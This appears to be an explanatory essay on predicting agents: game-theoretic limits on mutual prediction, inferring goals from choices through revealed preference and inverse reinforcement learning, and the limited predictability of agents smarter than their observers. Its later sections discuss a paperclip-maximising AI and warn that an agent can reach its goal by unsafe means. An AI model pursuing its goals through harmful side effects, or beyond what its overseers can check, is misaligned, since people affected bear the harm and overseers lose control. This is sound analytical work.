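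The same thing happens whenever both players are certain to choose a particular side. One wants the coins to match and the other does not, so they cannot both predict correctly and both choose what is best for them. For both to predict well, at least one must be choosing at random. Foster and Young count a forecast as good if it comes close to the probabilities the opponent is using, so a player does not have to foresee how a randomly chosen coin will lie.

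A rational player chooses at random only if both options have exactly the same expected value. Suppose Carl thinks Rosa will play heads with probability 0.4, buying any prize costs him 1 unit of utility, and a bag of chips is worth 1 to him. Let a cola be worth c. His expected values are

heads: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2

tails: 0.4 × c + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.4c − 0.6.

These are equal only if c is exactly 2. If a cola is worth 2.01 to him, he will certainly play tails.

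His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and on the moves he has seen. It cannot be adjusted to his own tastes, because Rosa does not know them and can learn about them only from his moves. After any number of days, there are only finitely many possible records of play, so he could have reached only finitely many forecasts. Each would make him indifferent only if his tastes satisfied an exact equation. If his tastes were drawn at random beforehand from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. The same is true of Rosa, so with probability 1 at least one of them predicts badly every day.

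The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of argument for players who think only about today. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. This case is harder because such players might respond predictably to each other's past moves without choosing at random. Foster and Young suppose that both players predict well for a long stretch. Each could get roughly zero by tossing a coin every day, and one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so neither can expect to get much more than zero. But if one were almost certain to choose a particular side, the other could exploit this and get more. Both must therefore choose at random on every day of the stretch. This requires each to be exactly indifferent between, for instance, playing heads on all those days and playing tails on all of them. Foster and Young show that this too has probability zero.

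### What it means to learn to predict

Let p(t) be the probability of heads that Rosa forecasts for Carl on day t, and let q(t) be the probability with which he actually intends to play heads. In this game, Rosa learns to predict Carl if, with probability 1,

[(p(1) − q(1))² + … + (p(T) − q(T))²] / T → 0 as T grows without limit.

Her average squared error must approach zero, so she can keep making bad forecasts forever as long as they become rare enough. If she were wrong only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, she would be wrong 11 times in the first 1,024 days, and her average would approach zero. Her average would stay at 1/4 if she always forecast one half while Carl was always certain to play one side or the other.

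The theorem applies to any finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount is added to each payoff. The players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, and may use any learning rule based on the moves they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

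Foster and Young derive a weaker result for every finite game. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution, there is a positive probability that a player never learns to predict. This probability might be tiny, because it comes from the chance that large random amounts turn the game into something like matching pennies. In the game with Top and Centre, small changes to the payoffs leave every dominated strategy dominated, so the players can still work out each other's moves.

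### Observers and approximate rationality

Foster and Young stress that it is the players who cannot predict one another's moves. An outside observer may find their average behaviour quite regular. Under the learning rule economists call fictitious play, each player expects the opponent to choose heads as often as in the past and chooses the best response to that forecast. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then approach those of the mixed equilibrium. The observer can therefore forecast roughly how many times Carl will play heads in a thousand days, even though Rosa continues to forecast his next move incorrectly.

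An observer who knew both players' tastes and learning rules could do still better, and calculate each move of short-sighted players in advance. Unlike Rosa, the observer knows Carl's tastes and does not respond to the forecasts with moves that Carl can see. If the observer used the forecasts to place bets that Carl could see, Carl might start responding to them too, like Bob the rebel in front of the prediction machine.

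The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player must always choose the better option, even if it is better by only a millionth of a unit. In 2003, Foster and Young studied players who choose almost optimally and whose choice probabilities shift gradually as one option becomes more attractive. These players form hypotheses about their opponents, test them against recent moves, and adopt new ones when the tests fail. Foster and Young showed that such players can come close to equilibrium most of the time without knowing one another's payoffs. Slightly imperfect players may therefore predict each other better than perfect ones, because someone who is almost indifferent chooses at random.

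In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein returned to Nachbar's difficulty and constructed a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could follow, as well as the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that set. Players can therefore start with a grain of truth. This does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Leike and colleagues' strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, unlike tastes drawn from a continuous range. The three researchers also found that a player with a grain of truth may still fail to learn the best strategy, because predicting how others respond to her usual moves does not tell her how they would respond to moves she never tries.

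## Can an agent's goals be read from its choices?

Rosa did not know which prizes Carl liked, and his moves were her only evidence. Economists have worked out how much an observer can learn about a person's value function from a record of choices. Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938 with the idea of revealed preference. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, we treat her as preferring the one she bought. This backward inference suits shopping well because an observer can work out the shopper's option set from prices and spending.

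### What a shopping record can show

Suppose Maya buys only apples and bread. In week 1 an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and in week 2 the prices are the other way round. Here are two records she might leave:

| | Week 1 purchase | Week 2 purchase | Cost of each purchase | Cost of the other bundle that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys mostly what is cheap | 4 apples, 1 loaf | 1 apple, 4 loaves | 6 | 9 |
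| She buys mostly what is dear | 1 apple, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 1 loaf | 9 | 6 |

If she buys mostly the more expensive food, she could have bought four apples and a loaf in week 1 and had 3 left over for more food. As long as she prefers more food to less, the bundle she bought must be strictly better for her than the cheaper one. By the same argument, her week 2 purchase shows the opposite. No fixed value function can rank each bundle above the other, so she was not maximising one. If she buys mostly the cheaper food, she could not have afforded the other bundle in either week, so her purchases don't conflict.

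The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Purchase x is revealed preferred to purchase y if Maya bought x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when she bought y.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some value function makes every purchase at least as good as anything else the shopper could afford. Under that function, some small change to any bundle must also make her better off. Without this requirement, a value function would exist for any record, because one that gives every bundle the same value makes every purchase optimal.

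Afriat's method is to look for a value U for each purchase and a positive rate λ for each week, which converts money into value. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) · (cost of s in week t − cost of t in week t).

If Maya buys what is dear, this requires U(2) ≤ U(1) − 3λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) − 3λ(2), which cannot both hold. If she buys what is cheap, we can set both rates to 1, and the conditions become U(2) ≤ U(1) + 3 and U(1) ≤ U(2) + 3. Any two values no more than 3 apart will do. For a apples and b loaves, each of these functions fits her record:

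- the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, which rates her two purchases equally
- the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b − 1, which rates the week 1 purchase higher
- the smaller of a + 2b − 1 and 2a + b, which rates the week 2 purchase higher.

So passing the test shows that some value function fits Maya's choices, but we still could not predict which bundle she would take if a friend offered her either one as a gift. The test can also be too easy to pass. If both prices had doubled between the weeks and she had spent the same total each week, any pair of purchases would have passed.

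### The same goods under another description

An observer can usually make an inconsistent record of choices consistent by describing the options differently. Perhaps Maya likes to serve her guests expensive food. Then bread at 2 a loaf and bread at 1 a loaf are different goods to her, so she never faced the same options twice and her choices don't contradict each other.

Sometimes it is plainly right to redescribe an agent's options. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices seem inconsistent if we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing", but they make sense if we distinguish "the last apple" from "an apple that leaves one for somebody else".

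But an observer who may always do this can make any behaviour consistent, just as Boland's maximiser could be maximising a different "something" each time. If apples on Monday and apples on Tuesday are different goods, we can't infer anything about the next purchase from the last. The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. To apply this limit, the observer needs a view about which preferences are rational, which can't be read from the record of choices.

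### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Shoppers choose from a menu, but many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem of inferring such an agent's goals and called it inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function, which represents the agent's goals.

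Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method with similar work that economists developed separately. They report that an early application, a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data kept back for testing. A later project inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route recommendations.

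Suppose future rewards shrink by a discount factor γ per step, so that a reward of 1 on the next step is worth γ now. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it does a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative a,

Q(s, the agent's action) ≥ Q(s, a).

Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these conditions. Every Q is then zero, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, and every policy is optimal. Afriat had to exclude the same solution. Ng and Russell excluded it by choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule picks one candidate, but the true reward need not satisfy it.

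Many less trivial rewards also fit. The best policy stays the same if every reward is multiplied by a positive number, or if a constant is added to every step of a task that never ends. It also survives a less obvious change called potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. For example, if γ is 0.9 and Φ is 4 in the park and 0 everywhere else, shaping adds 3.6 to a walker's reward for stepping into the park and subtracts 4 from the reward for her next step. When she enters, that later subtraction is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to her, so the two cancel. Over a whole walk, all such terms cancel except −Φ(starting state), which is the same whatever she does.

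An observer can also change the reward for outcomes that never occur without changing which choice is best. Suppose the left path leads to a café and the right to a library, and an agent always goes left. It may value either being in the café or walking on the left path. These two rewards differ only in what they assign to reaching the library by the left path or the café by the right one, which never happens. More generally, the observer can move reward between the possible results of an action as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

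How much an agent's choices reveal about its goals depends on how it chooses. A common alternative to perfect optimality is Boltzmann rationality, where the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's expected return, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Perfectly optimal behaviour narrows down the reward less. If an agent always picks the café over the library and the gym, any reward that ranks the café highest will fit.

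A noisy agent therefore reveals more than a perfect one. If β is 1 and the agent goes to the café 73% of the time and the library 27%, the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the café is worth about 1 unit more. An agent that always goes to the café shows only that the café is at least as good. But to calculate the difference, the observer has to know β and be right that the noise follows the formula.

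### What other environments can settle

If somebody swaps the paths, so that the left one leads to the library and the right one to the coffee, an agent that values coffee will go right and an agent that values the left path will go left. Watching the agent choose once after the swap is therefore enough to tell which of the two it values, which was impossible to tell from any number of choices before the swap.

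Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in inferring an agent's reward from its choices, according to the summary in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The first arises because adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which choice is best. No experiment can detect such a change, but it is harmless because the preferences stay the same. An observer can remove the second kind by watching the agent behave optimally in environments that cover every possible way for actions to lead to results.

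Nobody can run that many experiments, but fewer are needed when the agent's choices are noisy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. With only one environment, economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. A study of readers of serialised fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a model built on a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward and wrong predictions about new situations. Some predictions, though, are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so an observer can make them without knowing the true reward.

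All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its reward to its behaviour.

### A rational agent and its mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find the pair that produced it.

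Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy. The proof takes one line: for any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. The agent that walks to the café might therefore want anything at all. Some of the pairs that fit its behaviour are:

| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee | It takes the best route to what it values |
| Avoiding coffee | It does the worst it can by its own values |
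| Nothing | It makes a fixed series of moves whatever it values |
| Making exactly the moves it makes | It takes whichever move pays most at once |

The mistake could have serious consequences for somebody who acts on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which the result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the helper cannot rule that one out.

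Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit the policy can get the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra program, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
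2. Given the policy, a short program can construct the planner that always produces it, and pair that planner with a reward of zero. Another short program can construct the reward for making exactly the observed moves, and pair it with a planner that takes whatever pays most at once.
3. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.
4. Given any pair, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. This also takes only a short program, so a reasonable account of what somebody wants is about as simple as the account on which she wants the opposite and always fails.

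Someone could design a programming language in which the true pair has a very short description and the others have long ones. The result therefore holds only for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the true account of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones in step 2, though they give reasons rather than a proof. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers offered more for goods when the digits were higher, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person must include the size of each such bias, which the policy alone does not determine. People from different cultures, or even the same person on different occasions, also judge differently which choices are irrational.

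One could object that an agent that reliably ends up in a café does not want to avoid coffee in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret people at all unless we assume that they are mostly reasonable. This assumption rules out the mirror image, but as Armstrong and Mindermann would point out, nobody has learned it from behaviour. We also can't argue that evolution would have eliminated creatures that always fail to get what they want, because natural selection acts on what creatures do, and the agent and its mirror image do the same things.

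### Adding assumptions about how agents plan

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which aims are likely. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from behaviour. Researchers have tried several assumptions of this kind.

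One alternative to assuming perfect planning is to assume that agents plan sensibly but not very far ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a plan until it has used up a limited budget, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. It uses its only key to get closer to the gem instead of first collecting two more, and ends up stuck. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent did not want the gem. An observer using the researchers' model can recognise the move as a natural mistake by an agent that wants the gem but has not thought far enough ahead. The researchers report that their method inferred goals more accurately than a standard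 version of inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

These experiments show how much an observer can learn when it starts with a list of possible goals and a theory of why plans fail. Because the observer starts with those assumptions, the method does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) explicitly separate the features of an agent that the analyst fixes, such as its aim, from those she infers from its behaviour, such as how flexible its decisions are or how biased its beliefs are. They accept that the analyst must fix something, but not that she must assume perfect optimality. They suggest using this approach to describe how doctors make decisions.

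Another approach is to watch the agent in tasks where its aim is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several such studies, including one that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. The paper also proposes learning directly from such examples how to infer reward from behaviour, without first modelling how people plan. Rawat and Rust mention a similar study of professional tennis players. The researchers could safely assume that servers want to win, so they used the direction of each serve to infer what the servers believed about their chances. But an observer who uses known aims to infer unknown ones must assume that people plan in much the same way in both cases, and someone who drives carefully may not invest carefully.

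If we ask people what they want, their answers count as more behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, and an agent that always acted against its own values would also lie about them. Such an agent is a remote possibility, but Armstrong and Mindermann also raise the more practical problem that people describe their values differently depending on things as trivial as the order of the questions. Evidence of how an agent reaches its decisions would differ from both speech and action, because an agent that follows a fixed list of moves may behave identically to one that compares routes while carrying out a different computation.

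### When the assumed rationality is wrong

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) began a series of papers on this question with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

An observer who assumes that an agent always chooses optimally will misjudge its goals if it makes even one mistake. When the agent takes an action that isn't among the best by its own values, the observer will infer a reward that makes this action one of the best, and will then be wrong about what is best for the agent in that situation.

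If an observer assumes an agent is Boltzmann rational and is wrong only about how noisy it is, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the assumption can be further off, as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. People often don't meet even this condition, because a systematic bias can lead someone to choose the worse option most of the time.

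Errors about patience are more serious. Suppose Maya values a lunch at 3 and a concert at 10, and can have either lunch today or the concert in 30 days. Her true discount factor is 0.95 per day, so the concert is worth 10 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 2.1 to her now, and she takes the lunch. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.99 calculates that waiting reduces the concert's value by only about a quarter. He concludes that if the concert is worth 10, the lunch must be worth at least 7.4. If somebody then offers her either two lunches or the concert, both today, he will predict the lunches, assuming two are worth twice as much as one, but she will take the concert.

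Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity is very general. If the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, no standard model guarantees that the inferred reward has the right best policy, except where actions make no difference to what happens next. Potential shaping shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 3.6 for entering the park and the later deduction of 4 cancel. With a factor of 0.8, the deduction is worth only 3.2, so each visit brings a net gain of 0.4. If Φ were 4,000 in the park instead of 4, the gain would be 400, which could easily outweigh everything the walker cares about. A similar result holds if the observer is wrong about the effects of actions.

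*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same researchers, concludes that very mild errors in the model of an agent's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, the inferred preferences can be the exact opposite of the true ones even when the agent's behaviour differs only slightly from what the model predicts.

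This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on agents with very weak preferences. Someone who very slightly prefers the café might go there 50.1% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers the library might go to the café 49.9% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a tiny error is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest excluding rewards that are close to zero. Their theorems also describe the worst case, which may not be typical. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, but smaller errors as the model improved.

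More data does not correct a wrong model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a program learned a reward from people's comparisons between courses of events. The program could not fully observe those events, so it relied on its beliefs about them. More comparisons reduced the error due to chance but did not remove the error due to wrong beliefs.

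An agent that will eventually choose well can mislead an observer who assumes that it already does. Somebody new to films may watch a few from every genre before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the agent is still learning. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by assuming that the agent's most recent choice is best. But no method can guarantee good estimates of how much the agent values each option, because an agent that settles quickly on thrillers never shows how much it dislikes everything else. If the agent is instead Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and its estimates of its rewards become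 accurate, the observer can work out the differences in value from how often the agent chooses each option.

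## What can be predicted about an agent that chooses better than its observer?

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict how the agent will get it. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that Deep Blue's developers did not know which move it would make on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win.

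### Predicting the win but not the moves

A weak chess player who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in her position. Since she can't play that well, she can't always predict its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do. The rule is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about people with artificially increased intelligence.

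Yampolskiy turns the argument into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. At most, this shows that no person can predict every decision unaided. People may still predict some of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than random. For example, if Deep Blue's opponent leaves a queen where Deep Blue can take it for nothing, a beginner can usually predict the move.

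The principle is about what people can predict with their own skill in the time they have. A reader of the Arbital article objected that somebody could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. This is not a counterexample, because she could also play as well as Deep Blue by the same method. The method would also be very slow. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched between 100 and 200 million positions per second. At one position per second, a person would need at least 570 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

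The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being confident of the outcome while not knowing the action. As a chess program improves, a weak player becomes less sure of its next move but surer that it will beat her. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through unfamiliar streets can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. Even with a thermostat, which is no cleverer than its observer, we can predict that the room will stay at 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on. In each case, the agent adjusts its actions to the circumstances to reach a result we know in advance.

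The observer also needs a reason to think the agent can overcome the obstacles it faces. Deep Blue would almost certainly have beaten a weak player, but Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of the match with Kasparov, even before the last game.

In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a weak chess player estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast on every turn is the same for both opponents, yet she expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov.

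For example, suppose her opponent could sacrifice his queen, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that this wins and a 90% chance that it is a blunder. If Kasparov can see which it is, he will sacrifice only when it wins, so she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will do it. The computer will also do it one time in ten, but regardless of whether it works. If Kasparov sacrifices his queen, she can conclude that she is about to lose, but if the computer does, she can still be 90% sure that it has blundered. The two moves are equally probable, but only Kasparov's depends on facts about the position that she can't see.

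### At least as good as the observer's best

An observer who can't name the agent's choice can often still set a minimum on how well it will turn out on average. Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and Iris may open one door or accept a sure 6. An observer who knows only this would take the 6, because opening a door is worth 5 on average. But Iris has received a tip that is right 80% of the time, so she can expect 8 by following it. The observer can predict that Iris will average more than 6 without knowing which door she will open. If the tip were right only 55% of the time, opening a door would be worth 5.5 on average, so Iris would take the 6 and do as well as the observer.

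The general argument assumes that the agent shares the observer's information, may have some further evidence e, and weighs all of it correctly. Let c be its choice and b any option that the observer can think of and the agent could take. Then

E[v(c)] = Σ P(e) · max E[v(o) | e] ≥ Σ P(e) · E[v(b) | e] = E[v(b)],

where the maximum is over all the agent's options o and the sum is over everything it might have learned. Whatever the agent learns, its choice has at least as high an expected value as b, so the same is true on average. If b is the best option the observer can find, its expected value is a lower bound on the expected value of the agent's choice. The bound doesn't hold in every single case, since even with the better tip, Iris gets nothing one time in five.

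An agent with more information than the observer can still choose worse. If the tip is right 55% of the time but Iris believes it is right 80% of the time, she will open a door and average 5.5, which is less than the observer would have got by taking the 6.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out how good an expert's judgement must be. They ask when you should expect to do at least as well by letting the expert make any decision for you as by picking any particular option yourself. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every quantity X and every number t,

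E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is your own expectation. The expert doesn't have to be right every time, or even certain of its own expertise. The condition also tells you what to think once you have learned how the expert ranks two options. Let X be the value of A minus the value of B, and let t be 0. If you learn only that the expert rates A at least as highly as B, you should expect A to be at least as good as B.

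A supposed expert can fail this condition completely. In one example from Dorst and colleagues, it always gives 80% probability to the false one of two possibilities, so if you let it place even-money bets for you, you will lose every time. Even a real expert may meet the condition only for some questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

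Small errors of judgement may not matter. *Local Trust*, a less technical discussion of the same theory, describes a forecaster called Alice who is slightly overconfident. When she is 75% sure of rain, you should be only 70% sure. But if you have to choose now who will decide whether to take a later bet on rain, you can still do better by choosing her.

### When another option looks better

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains Yudkowsky's notion of instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in some domain if its strategy always satisfies its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. The article's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody predicts that it will carry out plan X, which would yield a million paperclips, and you think of plan Y, which would yield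 two million. You should then expect it not to carry out X, but you can't conclude that it will carry out Y, because there may be a better plan that you haven't thought of. If it does carry out X, either X is better than you thought or Y is worse.

This reasoning takes it for granted that the AI wants paperclips and is efficient. An observer who is not certain of both has three possible explanations when an agent chooses X although Y looks better:

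- The observer has misjudged X or Y.
- The agent has a different goal.
- The agent has made a mistake.

How likely each explanation is depends on how often it leads to a choice that looks wrong. This table gives invented figures for three chess games. Each entry gives the number of moves in a thousand that would look wrong for that reason, followed by their share of all the moves that look wrong.

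| | Observer misjudged | Different goal | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice watches a top chess program | 100 (97%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (2%) |
| A grandmaster watches a novice in a tournament | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 150 (98%) |
| A club player watches a grandmaster play her young son | 20 (9%) | 200 (90%) | 2 (1%) |

Later events can change these shares. Suppose the chess program in the first row goes on to lose, and that this happens after 1% of its good moves, half of its real mistakes, and every move it makes when it isn't trying to win. On average, the 100 good moves that the novice misjudged then lead to one loss, the two mistakes to one, and the move with a different goal to one, so each explanation now has a probability of one third.

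If the novice had started out certain that the program wanted to win and always chose the best move, she would still have to conclude that she had misjudged the position. Sceptical theists who are certain that God exists reason in the same way about evils that seem pointless.

Kasparov may have lost a game to Deep Blue because he trusted its judgement too much. In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell says that a bug made Deep Blue play a random and very bad move near the end of game one, which Kasparov won. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. In game two, Kasparov resigned in a position that he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it could not have made a mistake that allowed a draw.

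Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that the bug had no effect on Kasparov. He said Kasparov was shaken by a very strong move in game two, with which Deep Blue avoided a trap that usually caught computers. When Deep Blue later made a bad move, Kasparov could not believe that a computer would allow a draw. The two men disagree about what had impressed Kasparov, but both think he relied on the machine's judgement when he should have suspected a mistake. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, published in The Conversation, reports that later analysis of the machine's logs revealed several big mistakes. Kasparov also had little to lose by playing on, since resigning gave him no points and a draw would have given him half a point.

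Arbital says that ordinary players should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but that a grandmaster with hours to think need not. It says that no known agent is efficient in the world at large, and that companies are not, since investors may know for years that a company is making a mistake, and its share price may jump when it dismisses its chief executive. A critic in the discussion below the article objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on this kind of superiority, because a system can be smarter than people in some ways without being smarter in every way.

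### Testing the market and the model together

Economists face a similar problem when they test whether financial markets are efficient, meaning that share prices fully reflect all available information. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that far exceeds its earnings target. Nobody can say whether the share price reacted correctly without a model of how much it should have risen.

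Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of correct prices, so when a test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose small companies' shares return 12% a year, but under the model 9% would be enough to compensate investors for the risk. Investors may have undervalued the shares, or the shares may carry a risk that the model leaves out.

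Early researchers often looked for patterns in successive returns, assuming that an efficient market would have none. The Capital Spectator's *Fama, Market Efficiency, and the Latest Recap* quotes Fama as saying that these researchers did not realise this follows only if the returns investors require are constant, or at least have no such pattern themselves. If investors require higher returns during recessions, for example, returns can be partly predictable even in an efficient market. By 1991, some estimates suggested that as much as 40% of the variation in returns over two to ten years was predictable. Fama leaned towards the view that investors rationally required different returns at different times, but he admitted that the tests had not established this and probably could not.

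He thought the most direct evidence came from event studies, which track how prices respond to an announcement. Over a few days, the choice of risk model makes little difference, because a share that should return 10% a year should return only about 0.04% on an average trading day. If shares regularly rose by another 5% two days after good news, no plausible model of risk would explain it. An observer can test a chess program in a similar way by giving it positions where it can checkmate in one move. She can verify the checkmate herself, so if the program misses it, she can rule out having misjudged the position and conclude that the program either made a mistake or was not trying to win.

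### What the minimum leaves open

In noughts and crosses, an observer can list every possible line of play and work out which moves are best, so Vinge's principle does not apply. Somebody who knows the basic strategies can always draw with a perfect player. But she can't predict a perfect player's opening move, because all nine openings lead to a draw if both sides play well.

In richer domains, the agent may have options that the observer can't imagine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand bringing in cold water from a river, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know the facts that make it work. If they knew that a visitor from our time wanted to cool the house, they could still predict that he would do it at least as well as the river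 water would, but not how he would do it or how much cooler the house might become.

An observer who can't list all of an agent's options may still know some limits on them. Yudkowsky (2015), in the article's summary, says that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The laws of physics also exclude some options, and Michael Nielsen, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, argues from this that we could make some useful predictions even about a world dominated by AI.

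The lower bound applies only to what the agent values. A driver who cares only about reaching the airport on time may terrify his passenger on the way. Yampolskiy warns that most ways to reach a goal are unsafe or have bad side effects, so an observer who knows that an agent will succeed can't conclude that the result will be acceptable.

If the observer knows the agent's goal only roughly, the bound becomes weaker. Let V(o) be the expected value of option o by the agent's true goal, and W(o) its expected value by the observer's approximation. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If c is the agent's choice and b is the observer's best option, then

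W(c) ≥ V(c) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ W(b) − 2ε.

If b is worth 6 by the observer's approximation, and that approximation is off by at most ε = 1, she can conclude only that the agent's choice is worth at least 4 by the same approximation. To conclude this, she has to know that the error bound holds for the option the agent takes, which may be one she has never thought of. Observing the agent's past choices may not help, since many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

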